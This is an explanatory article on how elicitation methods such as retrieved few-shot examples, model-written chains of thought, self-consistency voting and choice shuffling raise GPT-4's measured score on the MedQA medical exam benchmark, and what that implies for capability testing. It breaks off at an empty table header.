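# How prompting changes measured AI capability: GPT-4 on medical exams and the problem of under-elicitation

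## What elicitation is, and why GPT-4 on medical exams became the test case

A large language model's score on an exam depends on both the model and how testers ask the questions. AI researchers use the term "elicitation" for everything testers do after a model's main training, through prompts, tools or light fine-tuning, to bring out its capabilities. One well-documented case involves GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

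That same month, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 81.4% on a benchmark called MedQA. Each prompt contained five solved questions followed by the test question, and the model replied with a single letter. In November, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported 90.2% on the same benchmark. The November team, nearly all at Microsoft and including several people who had worked on the March paper, gave the model no medical training. They changed the contents of the prompt and combined several answers into one, a method they named Medprompt. The improvement amounts to about 112 of the test's 1,273 questions.

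### Score, capability and the gap between them

Let S(m, e) stand for the score of model m under elicitation e. On MedQA the score is the share of questions that the model gets right. The e takes in every choice the tester makes: the wording of the prompt, any examples in it, room for reasoning, the number of answers, the rule that picks one of them, access to tools. In this notation S(GPT-4, five examples) = 81.4% and S(GPT-4, Medprompt) = 90.2%. A score belongs to the pair of model and elicitation. Capability belongs to the model alone, once somebody has fixed a budget B:

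C(m, B) = the highest S(m, e) over all e that cost no more than B

The budget may be set in model calls per question, computing time or an engineer's hours. Without a budget, the definition is too broad, because "light" fine-tuning with unlimited data amounts to building another model. The definition also needs a rule that e cannot use the answers to the test questions. A model given the answer key in its prompt would score close to 100%, and Nori and colleagues warn in the November paper that a prompt built on a lookup table of benchmark questions would do much worse on unseen questions.

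Nobody can try every e, so in practice a capability figure is the best score found so far. A default evaluation tries a single e, with one plain, fixed prompt and one answer per question. If a better e\* exists within the budget, the tester has under-elicited the model by S(m, e\*) − S(m, e), the elicitation gap. For GPT-4 on MedQA, the plain five-example prompt left a gap of at least 8.8 points, if the budget covers Medprompt's handful of calls per question. This assumes that GPT-4 did not change between March and November, which readers cannot check because its weights are unpublished.

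The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous abilities, uses the word "elicitation" in nearly the same way. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line or a Python interpreter, and choosing the best of several candidate answers. It also lists agent scaffolds (software that leads a model through repeated steps) and set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise each other. Medprompt uses only the prompt and a vote among answers, so it is a fairly modest form of elicitation by AISI's list.

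Linguists and psychologists draw a similar distinction between competence and performance. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky separated a speaker's competence, their knowledge of the language, from their performance, what they actually say on a given occasion, which tiredness and limited memory can impair. Psychologists use the same terms when a toddler fails a task, since the child may lack the concept or may only have misunderstood the instructions. Philosophers make a related point about dispositions when they note that a glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it survives a drop. Capability as a maximum over scores is a weaker notion than competence. It implies nothing about knowledge inside the model, and a test-taking trick that works across a whole benchmark counts towards it.

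### Few-shot prompts, chain of thought and temperature

The March paper by Nori and colleagues includes a question about a 72-year-old woman who has smoked a pack a day for decades. Three days after starting eyedrops for glaucoma, she gets badly short of breath on the stairs. The test-taker must choose the likely cause from (A) apraclonidine, (B) epinephrine, (C) latanoprost and (D) timolol. The answer is timolol, a beta blocker, which can tighten the airways even when given as eyedrops.

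A zero-shot prompt contains this question and its four options, perhaps with a line of instruction. Few-shot prompting puts some solved questions before it to show the model the format and kind of answer wanted, without changing the model's weights. With a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before choosing a letter, for instance that timolol blocks beta receptors in the lungs as well as in the eye and that a long-time smoker's airways can tolerate little further narrowing.

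Sampling temperature controls how random a language model's output is. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs mostly agree. At higher temperatures it can reason differently on each run and reach different multiple-choice answers, which gives the tester several to choose from.

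### MedQA, MultiMedQA and the human pass mark

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a dataset built from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. It contains real and mock exam questions collected from freely accessible websites. The US part has 12,723 questions, including 10,178 for training and 1,273 for testing. Some questions require a single fact, while others describe a patient at length and require several steps of inference to identify the diagnosis, treatment or mechanism.

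To stay within fair use, Jin and colleagues shuffled the options of the US questions and deleted one wrong option at random, leaving four, so random guessing scores 25%. Their best system in 2020, which searched 18 textbooks for relevant passages and used them to answer, scored 36.7%. They held that every question requires professional medical knowledge. Two medical doctors checked 100 of the US questions against the same textbooks and found enough evidence to answer 88 of them.

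Human candidates take the licensing exam in three steps, from the end of preclinical study to residency. Nori and colleagues, citing the exam's website, report in the March paper that candidates must answer roughly 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly to pass, though the threshold changes from year to year. MedQA only approximates that exam. Its questions come from unofficial sources, and Step 3 of the real exam also includes 13 computer simulations of managing a patient's care, so scoring 60% on MedQA is not equivalent to passing the licensing exam.

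MedQA is also part of a larger suite called MultiMedQA. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, a Google paper by Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), introduced the suite, which combines six existing datasets with a new one.

| Dataset | Where the questions come from | Answer format | Test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA (US part) | US licensing exam style | 4 or 5 options | 1,273 |
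| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 4 options | about 6,100 |
| PubMedQA | research abstracts | yes, no or maybe | 500 |
| MMLU clinical topics | six subjects, such as anatomy and medical genetics | 4 options | 1,089 |
| LiveQA | consumer questions to the US National Library of Medicine | long answer | 104 |
| MedicationQA | consumer questions about drugs | long answer | 674 |
| HealthSearchQA | common web searches about health | long answer | 3,375 |

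The long-answer sets need human graders, so models were compared mostly on the multiple-choice sets. Later papers count these as nine benchmarks because they report each MMLU subject separately. Some are very small. Medical genetics, for example, has 100 questions, so each question is worth a full percentage point. MedQA is larger, and its sampling error is about two points either way at scores in the eighties. A difference of 8.8 points is well outside that range.

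### The belief that specialists need specialist training

In the November paper, Nori and colleagues describe a prevalent assumption that general models cannot match specialist ones without intensive training in the specialty. There was decent evidence for it. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020) introduced PubMedBERT, a small model trained on biomedical text from the start. It did substantially better on a range of biomedical language tasks than models made the usual way, by taking a general model and continuing its training on medical text. *BioGPT* (2022) applied the same idea to a text-generating model, which used the design of OpenAI's older GPT-2, was trained on 15 million abstracts from the PubMed database, and set a record on PubMedQA.

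The cleanest comparison on MedQA itself may be between PubMedGPT and GPT-Neo, which both have 2.7 billion parameters. Singhal and colleagues list PubMedGPT, which was trained on biomedical papers, at 50.3%, and the general-purpose GPT-Neo at 33.3%. Seventeen points is a large difference to come from training data, though the two models may differ in other ways as well.

Larger general models had already challenged this belief by the end of 2022. Google's PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, scored 58.9% on MedQA with a few examples in the prompt. Flan-PaLM, a version further trained to follow instructions, scored 60.3%, and 67.6% when Singhal and colleagues sampled 11 chains of thought per question and took the most common answer. A weaker form of the belief survived, that one should take a large general model and then adapt it to medicine. Singhal and colleagues wrote that,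 given the stakes in medicine, "it is necessary to adapt and align the model with domain-specific data".

Med-PaLM was the first model built on that view. It kept Flan-PaLM's weights unchanged and added a short run of numerical vectors in front of every prompt. These vectors were trained on 40 examples that clinicians had written or approved. The aim was to give better long answers to patients' questions, and clinicians judged more than 92% of Med-PaLM's answers to agree with the scientific consensus, compared with about 62% of Flan-PaLM's. The adaptation seems to have made no difference on exam questions, where Med-PaLM's preliminary MedQA score was 67.2%, slightly below Flan-PaLM's.

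*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes Med-PaLM 2, which received more training. The team started from the newer PaLM 2 and fine-tuned it on the roughly 193,000 training questions in MedQA and MedMCQA, plus 64 consumer questions. Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% on MedQA with a five-example prompt and 85.4% with ensemble refinement, which takes 44 model calls per question. In ensemble refinement, the model first writes 11 answers with reasoning, then uses them to write 33 revised answers, and the most common revised answer becomes the final one.

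Med-PaLM 2's headline score of 86.5% came from a separate variant that the team had fine-tuned on MedQA alone. So the record set by the strongest specialist model of spring 2023 reflected both medical training and elaborate elicitation. In the main model, elicitation added 5.7 points with the weights held fixed.

### The March 2023 study

In March, by contrast, Nori and colleagues deliberately kept their method simple to find out what GPT-4 could do without skilled prompting. They reused the prompt template from the first Google paper, with small changes for a chat model. The prompt ended with the word "Answer" and an opening bracket, so that the next token would be a letter, and a setting in OpenAI's interface pushed the model towards the valid letters. The model produced only one token per question, so it had no room to write out its reasoning. For the five-example runs, they drew a new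 random set of examples for each test question from the rest of the same dataset.

GPT-4 scored 78.9% on MedQA with no examples and 81.4% with five, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 53.6% with five. Because MedQA is unofficial, researchers also tested GPT-4 on 2,173 self-assessment questions bought from the board that runs the US medical licensing exam, and on 376 official sample questions. With five examples, it scored 86.7% on each set, more than 20 points above the pass mark. About one in seven of the self-assessment questions referred to a picture or chart that the text-only model never received. It still got 70% of those right, partly by reasoning from the patient's history and ruling out options, which suggests that a high score partly reflects skill at taking exams.

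A high score could also come from having memorized the questions. To check, the researchers gave GPT-4 the first half of an official question and compared its continuation with the real second half. They found no near-exact matches, but they found many when they ran the same test on SQuAD 2.0, a well-known reading benchmark. They cautioned that a model may have seen a question without being able to recite it.

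| Model | Medical training | Elicitation | MedQA, 4 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-PaLM | no dedicated medical tuning | few-shot | 60.3% |
| Flan-PaLM | no dedicated medical tuning | 11 chains of thought, majority vote | 67.6% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | fine-tuned on exam and consumer questions | five-shot | 79.7% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | fine-tuned on exam and consumer questions | ensemble refinement, 44 calls | 85.4% |
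| Med-PaLM 2 variant | fine-tuned on MedQA only | best strategy | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 | no dedicated medical tuning | zero-shot | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 | no dedicated medical tuning | five-shot | 81.4% |
| GPT-4-base | no dedicated medical tuning | five-shot | 86.1% |

When Singhal and colleagues published Med-PaLM 2 in May, they compared its best result, 86.5%, with GPT-4's 81.4%. With five examples each, GPT-4 led 81.4% to 79.7%. That 1.7-point lead is within sampling error, and the two teams picked their examples differently, so the result is best read as a tie. Even a tie casts some doubt on the value of specialist training, since Med-PaLM 2 had been trained for the purpose on some 193,000 medical questions.

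Nori and colleagues also had special access to GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 from before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and behave safely. It scored 86.1%, about five questions short of Med-PaLM 2's record, so the later training lowered the public model's score by nearly five points under a plain prompt. Either the public model had lost some medical knowledge, or it still had the knowledge but asking for a one-letter answer no longer brought it out. The 90.2% that the public model later reached favours the second explanation, though a proper test would also run Medprompt on the base model.

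The March paper presents GPT-4's 81.4% on MedQA as a baseline and predicts that careful work on prompts would very likely raise it significantly. Two quick attempts in the paper did not raise the score significantly. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step before answering brought no gain on the official sample exam. Replacing the random examples with ones that clinicians had picked for the Google team raised the MedQA score to 82.3% but lowered scores on the three other test sets tried by a point or less each. Medprompt still uses worked examples and written reasoning as two of its three ingredients, but it selects the examples by their similarity to the test question and has GPT-4 write the reasoning for them.

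## Building the prompt: retrieved examples and reasoning written by the model

Medprompt's retrieved examples and model-written reasoning both rely on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains five examples, and a program picks a new set for every test question.

### How examples change the output

Solved examples leave a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, as they were. They change the output because the model computes each token's probability from all the text before it. If C stands for the examples, x for the question and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer y, then

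p(y | C, x) = p(y₁ | C, x) × p(y₂ | C, x, y₁) × …

A tester who replaces C gets different probabilities from the same weights, and the effect ends when the prompt does.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced this process inside three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts listed up to twelve sentences with labels that were often nonsense words. For example, a complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter had the label "bar", and a sentence about a lovely evening with friends had the label "foo". The model had to label the last sentence itself. It could not have memorized what "foo" meant in the prompt, so it had to infer the meaning from the examples.

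The models did this with attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the middle layers of the network, about twenty heads copy the class of each sentence (pleasant or unpleasant) onto the label that follows it. The position of the word "bar" then holds both the label and the class of the preceding sentence. At the unlabelled sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare its class with the classes stored at the labels and copy the matching labels. About two dozen other heads suppress the most recent label. When the researchers disabled those heads, the model became biased towards that label.

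To check the account, Gao and Gao compared prompts that differed in one respect and moved internal activations from one to the other. In one of the models, swapping the two labels throughout the prompt shifted the odds between them by a factor of about 1,300. In a prompt with six examples, replacing one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class shifted the odds by a factor of about 18, while replacing it with a different sentence of the same class shifted them by only about 8%. This is good evidence for how small models label sentences in two classes. GPT-4 answering exam questions is a much harder case, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on it without its weights.

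### What the examples convey

Five solved exam questions show GPT-4 the answer format and the kind of exam it is taking. One of them might also contain a fact needed to answer the test question.

*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase "Albert Einstein was" to show how examples identify a task. The phrase could continue with "German" or "a physicist". If the prompt first lists Tesla as an inventor, Newton as a mathematician and Curie as a chemist, a nationality becomes an unlikely continuation. The model could already produce either fact about Einstein, and the examples only indicate which one the user wants. The paper's mathematical analysis assumes that the examples and the question all share one task.

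Experiments in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) support the idea that examples mostly do this. The researchers took six language models, ran each in two ways, and replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks, far less than expected if the models were learning the task from the examples. Other changes lowered scores more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. So the models seemed to need the examples to show the range of possible answers and the type of text, and hardly at all to show the correct answers.

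That conclusion depends on the model. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in two-way tasks, so that positive examples were labelled negative and negative examples positive. This is a harsher test than random labels, which are still right half the time in a two-way task. Small models performed almost as well as before. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below chance, which means it had followed the flipped examples. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell no further than chance. GPT-3 was also the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, which may explain much of the disagreement. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise reports that flipped labels usually made two families of open models, LLaMa and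 Falcon, perform significantly worse.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that models use the examples in a prompt in two ways. In "task recognition", the model identifies a familiar task and relies on what it learned in training. In "task learning", it picks up a new rule from the examples. They measured recognition by giving the examples random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols such as numbers. With eight examples, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above the baseline on task recognition, and larger models did little better. Task learning improved a lot with model size and more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary labels.

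Wei and colleagues found that instruction training made Flan-PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels, but it did not follow flipped ones. Its accuracy against the true labels never fell meaningfully below chance, whereas plain PaLM's fell to 31%.

It's not obvious how much of this carries over to MedQA. Unlike "positive" in film reviews, option C has no fixed meaning. It is latanoprost in one exam question and something unrelated in the next, so there is no rule linking questions to letters for the model to learn. Five random examples also raised GPT-4's score only from 78.9% to 81.4%, which suggests it needed little help recognising the task. To help much more than that, examples would probably have to convey relevant facts or a way of reasoning.

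Examples can also lower accuracy, even when they are correct. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define the usefulness of an example as the error rate without it minus the error rate with it, which can be negative. In one experiment they gave models 32 labelled sentences from film reviews, some of them edited to reverse their meaning, with the labels updated to match. "I can say … this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", with the label "negative". As the share of edited examples rose, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the score with no examples at all. The researchers' explanation is that a prompt full of negations leads the model to treat negation as relevant to the question too. The harm was greater for smaller models and harder tasks. Testers therefore have to check whether examples resemble the test questions as well as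 whether their answers are right.

### Choosing examples by similarity

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, observed that GPT-3's score depended heavily on which examples it was given. On a sentiment task, five randomly chosen sets of examples gave accuracies from 86.9% to 95.8%. Then, for each of 100 factual questions, they gave GPT-3 either the ten most similar training questions or the ten least similar as examples. It answered 46% correctly with the similar ones and 31% with the dissimilar ones.

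Medprompt uses the method that they built on this result, with newer software. Nori and colleagues describe it in the November paper, and on MedQA it works as follows:

1. An embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, turns each training question into a vector, a long list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. The same embedding model turns the test question into a vector.
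3. A program computes the distance between the test vector and each training vector.
4. The five nearest training questions go into the prompt, with their reasoning and answers, ahead of the test question.

The distance in step 3 is one minus the cosine similarity. For a training question with vector v and a test question with vector w,

distance(v, w) = 1 − (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Here v · w is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Two vectors that point the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1.

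Suppose the test question is the one about the smoker who becomes breathless after starting timolol eyedrops, and its vector is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. The vectors in this example are invented, and real ones have far more components.

| Training question | Vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An asthmatic patient wheezes after starting propranolol | (6, 3, 2) | 7 | 20 | 20/21 = 0.95 | 0.05 |
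| Glaucoma drops darken a patient's iris | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.11 |
| A child breaks a forearm | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 10 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 0.33 |

The propranolol question ranks first by cosine similarity, which depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths. By straight-line distance, its vector is the farthest of the three from the test vector (4.2 units, against 1.4 for the iris question). If all the vectors had the same length, both measures would give the same order.

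Propranolol, like timolol, is a beta blocker. An example that explains why propranolol makes an asthmatic patient wheeze would nearly explain the answer to the test question. A randomly chosen MedQA training question would rarely be as relevant.

The language model may therefore be merely copying answers from the retrieved examples. Liu and colleagues tested this on film reviews by taking a vote over the retrieved examples' labels, without using GPT-3. With a general-purpose embedding model, the vote scored 50.2%, which is chance level, while GPT-3 scored 92.0% with examples chosen by the same embedding model. With an embedding model trained on a similar sentiment task, the vote alone scored 92.5% and GPT-3 added only about one point. So how much GPT-3 adds depends on how closely the embedding model's training matches the task. On MedQA, a vote over answer letters would be meaningless because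 the letters change meaning from one question to the next, but an example can still supply a useful fact.

The older approach used the same few expert-written examples for every question. For Med-PaLM, Google's team had clinicians write them. Fixed examples need no large training set, and an expert can check them. But five examples cannot represent all of medicine, and most will have little to do with any given test question. Retrieval avoids this problem if a large set of solved questions exists. Med-PaLM 2's developers had fine-tuned their model on MedQA's training questions. Medprompt looks up those questions at test time, so it also depends on thousands of labelled medical questions, even though GPT-4 had no medical tuning. This does not show whether the retrieved examples supply knowledge or only bring out what GPT-4 already knew.

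The five nearest neighbours aren't necessarily the best set of examples, since they may all illustrate the same point. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) instead selects examples based on the topics they cover. It cites earlier work that found the choice of examples matters more for in-context learning than any other factor, including their order and the wording of the template. The order of Medprompt's five examples is slightly unclear. Nori and colleagues sort them by a measure they call a similarity in one place and a distance in another, so the nearest example could come first or last.

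### Letting GPT-4 write the reasoning

MedQA's training questions come with the correct letter but no explanation. To get worked examples, Nori and colleagues had GPT-4 write the explanations. Their template contains the question, its options, and an instruction to write a chain of thought followed by a sentence that begins "Therefore, the answer is" and ends with a letter. If the letter matches the dataset's label, the program stores the question, its vector, the reasoning and the answer. Otherwise it discards the question. Retrieval then searches only the stored questions.

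The November paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-4 saw the correct answer before writing its reasoning. In an early passage and a figure caption, GPT-4 receives the answer along with the question. In the detailed account and the algorithm, it produces its own answer, which the program then checks. The second version is more plausible, because checking the answers would catch almost no errors if GPT-4 had already seen the correct ones. The difference matters because a model given the answer can write a justification for it without solving the problem.

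Zelikman and colleagues had already used this kind of filter in 2022, keeping only the reasoning that led to correct answers. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens without one. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3 write reasoning for arithmetic questions and did not check it against any labels. They expected examples similar to the test question to work better than random ones, but on the MultiArith dataset the similar examples did worse. On two datasets that came with reasoning written by annotators, similar examples did at least as well as random ones.

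| Dataset | Reasoning in the examples | Random examples | Similar examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiArith | written by GPT-3, unchecked | 86.2% | 82.8% |
| GSM8K | from an annotated training set | 47.6% | 48.0% |
| AQuA | from an annotated training set | 36.2% | 39.7% |

Zhang and colleagues call the cause "misleading by similarity". One test question asks how long a chef needs to cook the rest of 15 potatoes if he has already cooked 8 and each takes 9 minutes. The most similar questions are also about chefs and potatoes, and in some of them GPT-3 had mistakenly worked out the time for all the potatoes instead of the remaining ones. With those examples in the prompt, it repeated the mistake and answered 135 minutes, while with random examples it gave the correct answer of 63. GPT-3 had got 128 of the 600 questions wrong without any examples. It still missed 46.9% of those with similar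 examples, compared with 25.8% with random ones.

Zhang and colleagues had no labels to check the model's reasoning against, so they varied the examples. They sorted the questions into clusters and took one from each, so that the model's weakness on one type of question could spoil only one example. Medprompt has labels, so it can filter out reasoning that reaches a wrong answer, which makes it safer to retrieve similar examples. The filter and the retrieval step therefore depend on each other more than listing them separately suggests.

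### Errors that survive the filter

The filter removes reasoning that ends in the wrong letter but keeps faulty reasoning that ends in the right one. Nori and colleagues acknowledge these "false positives", some of which will be lucky guesses. Suppose GPT-4 reasons soundly on 80 of 100 training questions and guesses on the other 20. With four options, it would guess about 5 right, so about 5 of the 85 explanations the filter keeps, or 6%, would be unsound.

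Nori and colleagues also shuffled the options of each training question several times, had GPT-4 reason about each version, and kept the examples with correct answers. It is unclear from the paper whether they required GPT-4 to answer every version of a question correctly or judged each version separately. Judging them separately would let through many lucky guesses that the stricter rule would remove. Neither rule would remove reasoning based on a false medical claim that happens to favour the right option, because GPT-4 would pick that option wherever it appeared.

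Expert reviews give some idea of how common such errors are. For *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022), a medical expert checked 50 explanations that InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, had written for questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Of the 16 that led to the correct answer, 2 contained a wrong reasoning step, compared with 29 of the 34 that led to a wrong answer. In this small sample, then, the final answer was a fairly good guide to whether the reasoning was sound. But 20 of the 34 failures also contained at least one correct reasoning step, so a filter like Medprompt's discards some sound reasoning.

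A larger review found more problems. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 207 picture quizzes from a medical journal to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and physicians graded its explanations. Of the explanations that came with a correct answer, 35.5% contained a flaw. Most of the flaws were misreadings of the picture, which can't happen in a text-only exam. Errors in recalling medical knowledge (8.9%) and in reasoning (12.4%) are more relevant to MedQA. These figures are rough because most of the questions were graded by only one physician.

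The effect of a flawed example is less clear. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) finds that models are more sensitive to errors in an example's intermediate steps than to an error in its final answer. If that holds for GPT-4, Medprompt's filter checks the less important part. But Zhang and colleagues found that one or two wrong examples out of eight did no overall harm. With five examples per prompt and perhaps one explanation in ten flawed, most Medprompt prompts would contain at most one bad example. The filter is probably good enough for raising a score, though it would be a poor way to compile explanations for medical students.

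It also has the side effect of removing the training questions GPT-4 most often gets wrong. A test question on a topic where GPT-4 usually fails will then have fewer close neighbours left in the pool, even though a good example would help most on such questions.

### Clinicians' reasoning against GPT-4's own

Nori and colleagues compared the two sources of reasoning directly. They gave GPT-4 five fixed examples, without retrieving examples or combining several answers, and changed the chain-of-thought prompt.

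| Reasoning in the five fixed examples | MedQA |
| --- | --- |
| Written by clinicians, from the Med-PaLM 2 work | 83.8% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 86.9% |

The difference is 3.1 points, or about 40 questions. If the two runs had used separate samples of questions, the margin of error would be about 2.7 points, slightly less than the difference. Both runs used the same questions, which usually makes such a comparison more precise.

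The study offers two explanations. GPT-4's reasoning may suit its own strengths and limitations better than a clinician's does. Alternatively, the clinicians' examples may contain assumptions that do not hold across all of MedQA, while GPT-4's may be more neutral. The study does not show which explanation is correct.

It also leaves room for a simpler explanation based on length. According to the paper, GPT-4's explanations are longer and go in smaller steps. In the paper's example, a marathon runner has rib pain, and the task is to choose the muscle that would help correct a problem with ribs 4 and 5. The clinician explains that, of the four options, only the pectoralis minor starts from the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4 first names the main muscle used in breathing out, notes that it isn't among the options, and then explains how the pectoralis minor could move those ribs. A model that follows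 GPT-4's example will write more before choosing an answer. The clinician wrote for a reader who can fill in the gaps, but a model may need more of the steps written out.

One useful experiment would expand the clinicians' explanations to the length of GPT-4's without changing their content. Another would give GPT-4's explanations to a different model, which should benefit less if the explanations work because they match GPT-4's own habits. The paper does not specify whether both prompts contained the same five questions, which is also worth confirming.

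Even so, a tester who wants to elicit medical ability from GPT-4 needs only questions with known answers, not doctors to write the examples. That makes good elicitation much cheaper, and not having an expert is a weaker excuse for running a default evaluation.

### From hand design to prompt optimisers

Nori and colleagues developed Medprompt by trying strategies themselves. Prompt optimisers automate that search. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested several of these optimisers on seven benchmarks using DSPy, a framework in which a developer describes a task as a program with one or more calls to a language model. Each call has a prompt with blanks for an instruction and for up to K solved examples. The optimiser fills the blanks with the text that gives the highest average score on a set of questions with known answers.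 For a multiple-choice benchmark, the score can be the share of correct answers.

DSPy's simpler optimiser, bootstrapping with random search, begins much like Medprompt. It runs the program on training questions and keeps the outputs that score well enough as candidate examples. It then draws random sets of these examples, tries each set on separate validation questions, and returns the best. This selects examples by how much they raise the score, which is close to how Qiu and colleagues define usefulness. Medprompt uses similarity as a proxy instead of measuring this. But the optimiser uses one set of examples for the whole benchmark, whereas Medprompt picks a new set for each question.

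MIPROv2 searches over instructions as well. It collects candidate examples in the same way, and then a language model writes candidate instructions from a summary of the data, the structure of the program, some examples and the results of earlier trials. There are too many combinations of instructions and examples to try them all, so MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far to predict how a combination will score, and uses the predictions to choose what to try next.

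Aali and colleagues took the examples from training questions, ran the trials on at most 100 validation questions, and gave neither optimiser access to the test questions. They allowed up to three examples per prompt, with 16 trials for random search and 13 for MIPROv2. They tested six models, from the small open model Qwen3 4B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 Mini, and averaged the scores across models and benchmarks. The average was 60.5% with the plain prompt from HELM, a public benchmarking framework, and 61.4% with DSPy's version of the same prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2%, and the optimisers reached 66.3%.

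So on average the search added almost nothing once the model was reasoning before it answered, but some individual effects were larger, in both directions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, random search raised GPT-4o from 67.6% with plain step-by-step reasoning to 71.1%. On the same benchmark, MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3 70B from 68.5% to 56.5%, below the 64.7% it scored with HELM's plain prompt. The optimisers had only 35 training and 35 validation questions there, so each validation question was worth nearly three points and a bad prompt could easily get the best score by luck.

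Aali and colleagues also tested a standalone version of GEPA, which they describe as a "reflective" prompt optimiser, outside DSPy. On MMLU-Pro, it raised GPT-4o's score from 62.2% under HELM's prompt to 73.2%, but Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 64.7% to 63.4%. On IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a model followed instructions, Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with a plain prompt, 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning, 78.4% with GEPA and 78.8% with MIPROv2. Gains this large can change how models rank against each other, but a tester who runs only one optimiser on one model can't know in advance whether it will help.

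## Sampling several answers and selecting one

Retrieved examples and model-written reasoning both improve the prompt for a single answer. Medprompt sends that prompt to GPT-4 five times, with the options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. Taking the most common of several answers is an earlier technique called self-consistency, and reordering the options corrects for the model's tendency to favour certain positions in a list.

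### Self-consistency

Testers who used chains of thought at first took one chain per question, at temperature zero. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed taking many:

1. The tester gives the model a few solved examples with reasoning, followed by the question.
2. The model answers the question several times at a temperature above zero, so its reasoning varies.
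3. A program ignores the reasoning, counts the final answers and returns the most common one.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a word problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Two of the three sampled chains of reasoning reach the correct answer, $18, by different routes, while the third makes a mistake. They hypothesize that correct chains agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones, presumably because there are many ways to go wrong.

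They took 40 samples per question, at temperature 0.7 for PaLM and GPT-3 and 0.5 for the smaller UL2.

| Model | Benchmark | One answer, temperature zero | Vote over 40 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| PaLM | AQuA (algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| PaLM | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | GSM8K | 60.1% | 78.0% |
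| UL2 | GSM8K | 4.1% | 7.3% |

These gains required no training and no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt. But voting can't help if the model never produces the right answer. On puzzles that involve joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored 0% both with a single answer and with a vote among 40.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain's vote by the probability PaLM assigned to the chain. When they adjusted for length, this made almost no difference (74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote), because PaLM assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong chains. Without the adjustment, the score was 59.9%. A chain's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the chain gets longer, and a few short chains can outweigh all the others.

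### Position bias and choice shuffling

A model with position bias favours an option because of where it appears in the list. Nori and colleagues report that GPT-4 can show this bias, though less severely than other models. Repeating the same prompt doesn't remove the bias, because the same option is in the favoured position every time.

Medprompt therefore shuffles the test question's options before each call. The five invented replies below show how this works for the question about the smoker who becomes breathless after starting glaucoma eyedrops.

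| Call | A | B | C | D | Reply | Option chosen |
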